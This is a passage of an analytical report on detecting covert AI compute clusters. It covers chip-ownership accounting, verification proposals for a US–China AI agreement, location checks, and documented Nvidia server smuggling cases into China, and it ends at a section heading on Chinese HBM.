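Accelerators are hard to trace because companies lawfully sell millions of them a year. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100e, and by July Koopmanschap and Barten were using a total of 20.2 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100e is 0.5 percent of the July total, and one of 10,000 is 0.05 percent. Orders of that size don't stand out, so an analyst has to add up all the chips ever sold and subtract those with a known owner.

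### Subtracting the known owners

Epoch AI estimates the sales of the five main designers from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. It then uses similar evidence to assign the chips to large owners and puts the rest under "Other." It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

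Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 15.7 million chips, out of 20.2 million, that Epoch AI traced to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this million as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

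The one million figure is their judgment, not a calculation. To reduce the remainder to that number, analysts would have to find owners for 3.5 million chips, more than three-quarters of it, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of "Other." Chinese chips are a particular problem for an analyst looking for a secret Chinese cluster, because Epoch AI assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to China without identifying its owner.

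Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips," but the figures are almost certainly in H100e, because Epoch AI calculates its ownership shares in that unit. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's work on smuggling, describes nearly 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That implies a little under 1.2 million H100e for China, close to the 1.12 million in the ownership data. The unit matters to anyone who has to find the hardware, because a million H100e could be about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs or three million older chips, each with a third of an H100's computing power.

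A limit of a million H100e doesn't rule out much. It would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100e, and it is nearly the computing power Epoch AI finds at the whole of Colossus 2. The estimates are also too rough to reveal one such cluster, because a 1 percent error in the total would be 202,000 H100e, about twice the cluster's size.

### The nuclear material balance

Nuclear inspectors do a similar subtraction, called a material balance, for each declared plant that handles uranium or plutonium:

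material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The material balance is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

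Chips are easier to track than uranium because an inspector can count them exactly. They are also harder to get from an unknown source. A state might mine uranium in secret, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently hide a factory for frontier AI chips, since it would be too large and complex.

The chip balance lacks a closing stock. Epoch AI can estimate what companies bought, but nobody has counted the chips in the world's data centers. Unlike nuclear operators, most chip owners don't have to keep accounts for inspectors. Foreign data centers with a special American authorization are an exception and must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

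Some chips also fail and have to be replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, owners worldwide would scrap about 91,000 H100e a year from a stock of 20.2 million. That is almost enough for the larger cluster, so inspectors would need proof that chips reported as scrap no longer worked.

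### The AI Futures Project's estimate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides could audit.

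The supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, quoted in a reader's comment on the plan, also estimates how much China could hold back. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence." This is an 80 percent confidence interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

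The table applies these percentages to the 20.2 million H100e in the ownership data:

| Amount | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller hidden cluster | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| AI Futures Project, low end | About 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Larger hidden cluster | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| AI Futures Project, high end | About 283,000 | 1.4% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit | About 1 million | 5% |
| Not traced to a company | 4.5 million | 22% |

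Even the low end is twice the size of the smaller cluster. The amounts would be larger by the time of the deal, since the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The reader who quoted the estimate took its median to be 1.5 million, and a co-author replied that this number did not yet account for detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100e.

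The estimate assumes that both governments act competently, that the United States follows the plan's policies, and that China has only a year to prepare, although a state that expected a deal might start earlier. "Unambiguous" is also a high standard, because American officials could have strong suspicions well before they had proof. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone would have to decide whether a discrepancy in the count was an accounting error or part of a covert project.

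Many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and the team remains substantially uncertain. They think further work could improve the analysis considerably, and they ask whether governments or companies could do something soon to make such projects much less viable.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them because they are in huge data centers and the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* similarly summarizes the case for the plan, putting about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centers that owners could declare, though an owner could also decline to do so.

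The group can tolerate a remainder of this size because it expects a small secret project to progress slowly. It estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power for research. The plan could work even if its count missed a cluster of 100,000 H100e, but a treaty that banned any such cluster would need a much more accurate count.

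### Why track chips instead of buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, favors tracking chips over looking for secret sites, mainly because a state could divide its training among many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and air cooling may be enough. Scher and Thiergart think a determined government would divide the work even if that made a training run 30 percent more expensive.

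Scher and Thiergart also argue that a search for data centers would take in too many sites. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data-center power was used for work other than AI. Inspectors would have to visit many sites with no accelerators, including some that run classified government networks. Even at sites with accelerators, the inspectors would be asking about the chips. But fewer than 20 factories make the chips that AI needs, so monitors could follow new accelerators from the time they are made.

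This argument is strongest for chips that have not been made yet. With inspectors at the factories, governments could record each new accelerator and follow it to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this failed, governments could stop production altogether. Chips already in use are harder to track because monitors must first find them, and some will be in the sites that a government is hiding.

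*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that governments could find large data centers within days or weeks and bring most AI chips together under monitoring, but that showing no country is running a secret project with undeclared chips would be a significant challenge. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would require monitoring of groups of chips with as little computing power as 16 H100s. Estimates based on company earnings are far too imprecise to reveal a group that small.

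MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic. It argues that locating a very large percentage of chips at the start would give an evader little opportunity to withhold any. But more than 99.5 percent of today's stock would have to be located to leave fewer than 100,000 H100e unaccounted for.

### Resale, rental and old chips

Customer records often lead only to a reseller. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Many of the rest buy through a few large distributors, which usually sell to smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it would be impractical to follow every chip through this network, because the records belong to many companies in many countries.

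Under American law, Nvidia or a server maker is liable for a reseller's diversion of goods only if it knows that the reseller plans to divert them. It must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it can't deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also subject to the American rules, but investigators may need another government's help to get their records. The 98.5 percent estimate therefore depends on getting records from far more companies than Nvidia and TSMC.

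A renter can use a chip without owning or moving it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. A secret program could rent computing power through a front company while every accelerator stayed where its owner had declared it, so a count would find none missing. The cloud company would have to check its customer's identity to notice the program, which is why ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for such checks. A state that rented in another country would have no cluster of its own to hide, but a foreign company could cut off its access.

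Old chips make the starting stock uncertain. Epoch AI's ownership data starts in 2022 and is weaker before 2023, so it misses some accelerators that still work. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives an AI chip a life of only a few years. That estimate is a good guide to when a company will want a faster chip, but the hardware can last longer. If failures stayed at 0.45 percent a year, about 96 percent of a hidden stock would still work after ten years. Wear would probably raise the failure rate, but a program that couldn't buy new chips could keep its old ones running.

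Used chips can also change hands several times, and a company that replaces its accelerators may sell them to a dealer who keeps poor records. A secret program would need more used chips than new ones, but they would be much harder to trace using the manufacturer's records.

### What a registry would add

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, keep a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Officials could then identify which chips were missing, rather than only estimate how many. If a server turned up in the wrong country, they could look up its last registered owner and ask what had happened.

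BIS could check the registry by tracing the chain of custody for a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. These would show where each chip was last accounted for, but people can forge them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low and expect it to work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. A government running a secret program would be harder to catch than these smugglers.

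They have more confidence in asking owners to return particular chips. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a fraction f of the registered chips had disappeared, the chance that n requests would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half a percent of the chips were missing, 600 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Sending those requests would be far cheaper than inspecting every data center. But an owner might have an innocent reason for missing the deadline, so BIS would still have to investigate. The method also works only for registered chips whose owners have to answer to BIS, so it would miss old stock that was never registered and chips that a state made for itself.

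Serial numbers alone are not enough because they are only labels. Prosecutors in a 2026 smuggling case allege that dummy servers with copied serial numbers stood in for real ones during an inspection. A more reliable test is to switch on the chip and check its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

### Checking a chip's location

The same key can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs a reply that only it could produce. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most about 100 kilometers between the server and the chip. A reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 500 kilometers away.

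Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The check works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse. The operator of a hidden cluster could also keep its chips disconnected. They would then stop responding, but they would count as unaccounted for only if owners had a legal duty to keep them responding.

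Delays on ordinary networks make the measurement less precise. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem on a mobile network. To accept nearly all honest replies over standard 5G, the checker had to allow 39 milliseconds more than the fastest reply took. A smuggler could use that allowance to relay the signal over nearly 4,000 kilometers of fiber. A faster type of 5G service cut the allowance to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometers. However, the paper's design puts a radio inside the chip's package, so it could not help with accelerators already in use.

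Nvidia's own version is voluntary. The company has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it will appear first on Blackwell chips. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the data center's operator installs the reporting software and can disable or remove it. It can help an honest company track its equipment, but the operator of a secret cluster would have no reason to use it.

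The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as proposed legislation in September. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, without specifying which. Because it would apply only to exports, it would not cover the chips that China makes for itself. The commentary on the draft treaty estimates that governments could add security features to chips already in use within one to two years, but only if they were already tracking those chips.

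## What do the chip-smuggling cases show about how much is noticed?

No registry records where every accelerator is, so the best evidence of how many can disappear comes from smuggling into China that violates US export controls. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed some of this smuggling, and researchers have tried to estimate the rest.

### Epoch AI's estimate

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, April 2026) compiles allegations from indictments and news investigations about chips that left lawful supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

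Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that total. The larger, at about 141,000 H100e, is the prosecution of three people connected with the server maker Supermicro. The other, at 111,000, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing GPUs having gone to China.

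A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, and Epoch AI estimates the trade from both ends. At the supply end, it discounts the allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, then scales up the remainder:

total smuggled = credibly reported chips ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25 percent of chip smuggling comes to light, so it counts four smuggled chips for every one credibly reported. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI based the 25 percent figure on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which found detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Its median estimate is about 530,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

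At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months. Including an allowance for users who import chips without a dealer, this method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

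Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which narrows the interval. The interval may be too narrow, because both methods depend heavily on what journalists found.

| If the true total was | Documented share (282,000 H100e) |
|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e (low end) | 97% |
| 660,000 H100e (median) | 43% |
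| 1.6 million H100e (high end) | 18% |

The 43 percent is higher than the assumed detection rate because the documented total includes chips that may never have reached China. The total also includes the Supermicro case, which prosecutors announced only in March 2026. Without that case, the documented total is 141,000 H100e, or 21 percent of the median, which is the most the public could have known about at the end of 2025.

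Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered a shorter period. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would probably grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

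### The Supermicro case

The four main prosecutions differ a great deal in size and in how quickly charges followed.

| Case | Cover story | Route to China | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, $2.5 billion | A Southeast Asian company would use the servers | Often from the US through Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Purchases in 2024–2025, charges in March 2026 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
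| Earthmade, over $300 million | Permitted buyers in third countries | Malaysia and Singapore | Purchases in 2023–2024, charges in September 2026 | Owner charged, no trial yet |
| Operation Gatekeeper, at least $160 million | US or other permitted customers; "generic computer parts" | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong | Exports from October 2024 to May 2025, first guilty pleas in October 2025 | One man and his company guilty; two others charged in late 2025 |
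| Taiwan, 130 servers | The servers would stay in Taiwan | Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, or direct | First detentions in May 2026, charges in August | Nine people indicted |

The largest case involves Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for itself, and that false records given to Supermicro listed that company as the end user. After delivery, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

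Two sets of inspectors then checked for servers that had already gone. In August 2025, Supermicro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, but prosecutors say the team saw non-working dummies. In December, the day before a US Commerce Department inspection, a security camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

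Prosecutors have not explained what first made anyone suspicious. But they allege in the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, that the Southeast Asian company "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, a clue that was available early. The Commerce Department also put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the charges, and before the public heard about the case.

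By then, the Department of Justice alleges, at least $510 million worth of servers had gone to China in roughly three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price of computing power in this case, that is about 29,000 H100e, nearly three times the size of the smaller hidden cluster. The department brought charges ten months later.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court next May, while Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the company says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

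### The other American cases

Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles called Earthmade, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes one of the orders. In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained GPUs, which at the time needed an export license for China but not for Malaysia. In March a co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

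So an official in the transit country had the essential fact in writing within about two months of the order. A US grand jury indicted Lui two and a half years after that email. It is unclear how American investigators found the scheme, or whether the email played a part. Earthmade is also missing from Epoch AI's documented total, which predates the indictment. At the price of those 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 GPUs if each held the usual eight. Prosecutors had probably not yet brought all their cases over 2024 smuggling when Epoch AI compiled its total.

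In Texas, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu and others falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. In a related scheme, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN." Intermediaries had bought the chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or other countries that didn't need a license.

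This investigation stopped some of the goods. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hsu's GPUs as having reached China. One defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped invent a story to get detained equipment released. The Justice Department didn't disclose what led agents to the network, though the payments from China would have been hard to explain if the customers were American.

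Two smaller cases show how implausible a cover story can be. In November 2025, agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California (Fortune, 2025). The nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a Florida property company that had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes. Epoch AI counts 400 older A100 chips in that case, equivalent to only 126 H100s. In the second case, two people in California were accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

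### Taiwan's indictments

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on August 24, 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU. The paperwork allegedly stated that all 130 would stay in Taiwan. *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56 before they left Taiwan, although the exporters had declared them as bound for Japan, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

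At eight GPUs each, the 74 servers that got through would hold about 1,500 H100e. That is small compared with the American cases, but this case involved people who were supposed to prevent such sales. Any purchase of more than eight high-end servers requires company staff to visit the customer. Prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the release of the GPUs. They also charged two Supermicro sales managers and the chief executive of one of its distributors, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan and created fake websites.

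Supermicro attributed the arrests of its two former employees to its own cooperation with the authorities. Prosecutors had detained the first three suspects in May, and charges followed about three months later. Most of the defendants face charges of forgery and breach of trust. None is charged with breaking American export rules, which is not a crime in Taiwan, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. Singapore similarly charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. In both places, prosecutors could bring a case because somebody had lied to a supplier.

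### Comparison with the Khan network

The chip smugglers used much the same methods as Khan's suppliers: front companies, false end-user statements and repackaging in a third country. Their goods went mostly through Southeast Asia instead of Dubai, though both groups used Malaysia.

Smuggling chips was much simpler than supplying a secret centrifuge plant, because a chip smuggler buys a finished server instead of having workshops make a hundred kinds of part. As a result, there are fewer suppliers who might become suspicious and fewer technical messages for an intelligence agency to intercept. But the money is harder to hide, because one shipment of servers can cost more than a small centrifuge plant.

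The insiders were also more powerful. Khan relied on small contractors, while prosecutors in the chip cases have accused a co-founder of Supermicro, one of the largest server makers, and a manager at Nvidia. A central compliance office like the one that caught Pakistan's pump buyers works poorly if a senior executive is helping the customer answer its questions. Supermicro's compliance staff still mattered, since the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for them and for government inspectors.

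### Commercial buyers

Most of the known smuggling seems to have served companies that wanted better chips than they could buy legally. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Another dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

One possible exception appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), where an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government." Accounts of the indictment, however, describe the buyer of the 27 servers only as based in China. Even a sale to a public body would not by itself show that a secret cluster exists, since a state university or police department might want the same hardware.

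Commercial demand made this trade unusually visible. Dealers needed strangers to find them, and they could advertise because selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024. A government that used its own front company would have no reason to post photographs of its servers online, so the evidence behind half of Epoch AI's model would be missing.

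Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips (range 57 to 96 percent) pass through dealers or brokers whom journalists could in principle discover. At its median estimate of total smuggling, the other 18 percent would be about 119,000 H100e, enough for the larger hidden cluster. Epoch AI chose a high share for intermediaries partly because all the known diversion cases involved them. But cases with more people and transactions are more likely to become known, so the true share could be lower.

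A secret program might also buy from the dealers. If the chips were already in China, investigators could trace the smuggling route from the factory to the border without learning about the cluster.

### Open procurement records

Some Chinese buyers requested restricted chips in public documents. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined thousands of AI-related tenders that the Chinese military published over three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

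The examples McFaul and Bresnick describe are small. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A tender in July was for a server with H20s for simulations. Another, from 2024, was for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide A100 or older V100 GPUs. A tender shows what a military unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot judge how many American chips the military uses, and that their sources offer limited visibility into offensive cyber work. A secret program would be similarly hard to see in those sources.

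Universities left similar records. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* finds at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The GPUs were often single lines in large orders for many products, supplied by regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia equipment. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Even a hundred times as many chips would total well under 10,000 H100e.

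The plans for data centers in Xinjiang were much bigger. Bloomberg News reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. If all the chips were H100s or H200s, which compute at the same speed, they would equal 115,000 H100e, slightly more than the larger hidden cluster.

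Here, public documents pointed to a cluster-sized purchase before most of the chips were known to be in place, which none of the prosecutions did. But the companies had filed the documents themselves, to get approval and attract suppliers, and the documents described only plans. A company may overstate what it will build to impress local officials or investors, and it may fail to get the chips. Analysts who added such targets to known smuggling could overcount, as they would if they counted every inquiry for ring magnets as an order.

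A government project that had to stay secret could skip most of this paperwork. A state can exempt sensitive work from competitive bidding and public accounting, or assign the purchase to a company that already buys accelerators for ordinary customers. Finding no public tender is therefore weak evidence that no program exists. The searches are still worth doing because large projects involve many offices, and one of them may publish a secret document by mistake.

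### Early warning and reconstruction

Authorities intercepted a few shipments before delivery. Taiwan's customs officers stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43 percent, and the agents in Operation Gatekeeper seized goods before they left the United States. In the larger cases, prosecutors mostly described smuggling that had already taken place. Once they had a suspect, they could read years of messages, invoices and bank records. Epoch AI similarly notes that catching a repeat offender once may expose their earlier sales.

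For a hidden cluster, a delay of several months can be too long. If a prepared site had received the servers that left in April and May 2025 and installed them in three months, it could have been running for about seven months before prosecutors announced the charges. By reconstructing the purchases afterward, investigators could still learn roughly how many chips the program had, where they went, and which supplier to watch next.

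Governments act sooner than the public dates suggest. The Commerce Department had arranged its inspection in December 2025, three months before the Supermicro charges, and had held up shipments to the buyer. Intelligence agencies may know about other schemes that they prefer to keep watching, as they did with Khan. Enforcement has also been underfunded. CNAS found that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on the chip controls, and that smugglers had probably earned more than twice that budget in three reported cases. A better-funded agency could notice more than the 25 percent that Epoch AI assumes.

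It would also see some purchases sooner. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Lui's shipments to Kuala Lumpur needed no license. Under the new rule, an official can ask before the sale where a little-known company plans to put thousands of servers and how it will power them. The front company in the Supermicro case would have found that harder to answer than a request for a signed end-user statement, because it allegedly had room for only a fraction of what it ordered.

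## What can be noticed when a state makes its own accelerators?

A state with its own chip industry can supply a hidden cluster from its own factories, without smuggling in finished accelerators. Its foreign purchases then shift to the memory, machines and materials that those factories need. The factories may place these orders years before anyone switches on the cluster, and they also make chips for ordinary customers. China is the main example, and Huawei's Ascend line is its leading family of accelerators.

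An accelerator does its calculations on a processor die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, in China. But analysts who took one apart found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

### High-bandwidth memory

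Most computers keep their memory chips on a circuit board, some distance from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires, which carry far more data per second than a circuit board can.

Accelerators need fast memory because a large AI model doesn't fit inside the processor, so the chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes a second, so the chip can read its whole memory in 36 milliseconds. The 950PR, which has the same processor die but slower memory, takes 80 milliseconds to read 128 gigabytes. Generating an answer with a language model requires reading its numbers over and over, so the 950PR is a poor choice for that work.

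Of the three main makers, SK Hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions* points out that these companies don't offer HBM on the spot market, where anyone can buy ordinary memory at the day's price. Hardly anyone has a use for loose HBM (stacks not yet joined to a processor) except companies that make accelerators or a few other specialized chips, and the packaging plants that work for them.

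Loose HBM therefore has few makers and few legitimate buyers, and an analyst can count the stacks. In these respects it is more like maraging steel than a finished accelerator. An order from an unknown trading company would be suspicious, but an order from Huawei would show only that the company plans to make more chips.

### Huawei's stockpile

In December 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own, and officials normally refuse licenses. The rule also binds the South Korean makers because they use American technology. But the plan had leaked to Bloomberg that August.

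Huawei used the time to stockpile HBM. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the company had enough for at least a year of expected production. Most of it came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki, *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, puts the total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each.

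A purchase that large is good evidence of future accelerator production, but weak evidence of when the chips will appear or who will get them. Any Chinese chip company would have bought early if it expected a ban. The stockpile also made later purchases unnecessary, so there were none to detect, and Iran's spare centrifuges could have the same effect. Huawei was still building 910Cs with Samsung's memory in 2026, when Epoch AI expects the supply to run out.

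### The trade in loose memory since the controls

Chinese chipmakers now buy much of their foreign HBM through unofficial channels. A broker in Shenzhen told the news site The Information that the price of one stack of HBM3E, an advanced type, had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes that report and the objection that it relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules. Those rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but whether they restrict a packaged chip depends on its processor, and smugglers have reportedly used this gap to get memory into China.

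Huawei has also reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip. A cluster owner's purchases could then include HBM, which buyers of Nvidia racks never order separately.

The quantities would be hard to overlook. An Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so the larger hidden cluster, at 100,000 H100e, would need about 200,000 of them. Assuming four stacks per chip, the 800,000 stacks would cost $3.2 billion at the Shenzhen price, about as much as the whole cluster would cost if built with Nvidia racks. The cluster would also need two and a half times as much smuggled HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in 950DTs in 2026.

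But Huawei has other sources of memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100e, divided as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably slower, non-HBM memory from a Chinese maker | 750,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

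Half of these chips probably contain no HBM. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM but has not disclosed how it is made, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM because the memory is slow and, in a purported photograph of the chip, sits too far from the processor. A secret program that accepted slower memory could use such chips to avoid buying HBM, the most distinctive purchase.

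### Chinese HBM in late 2026

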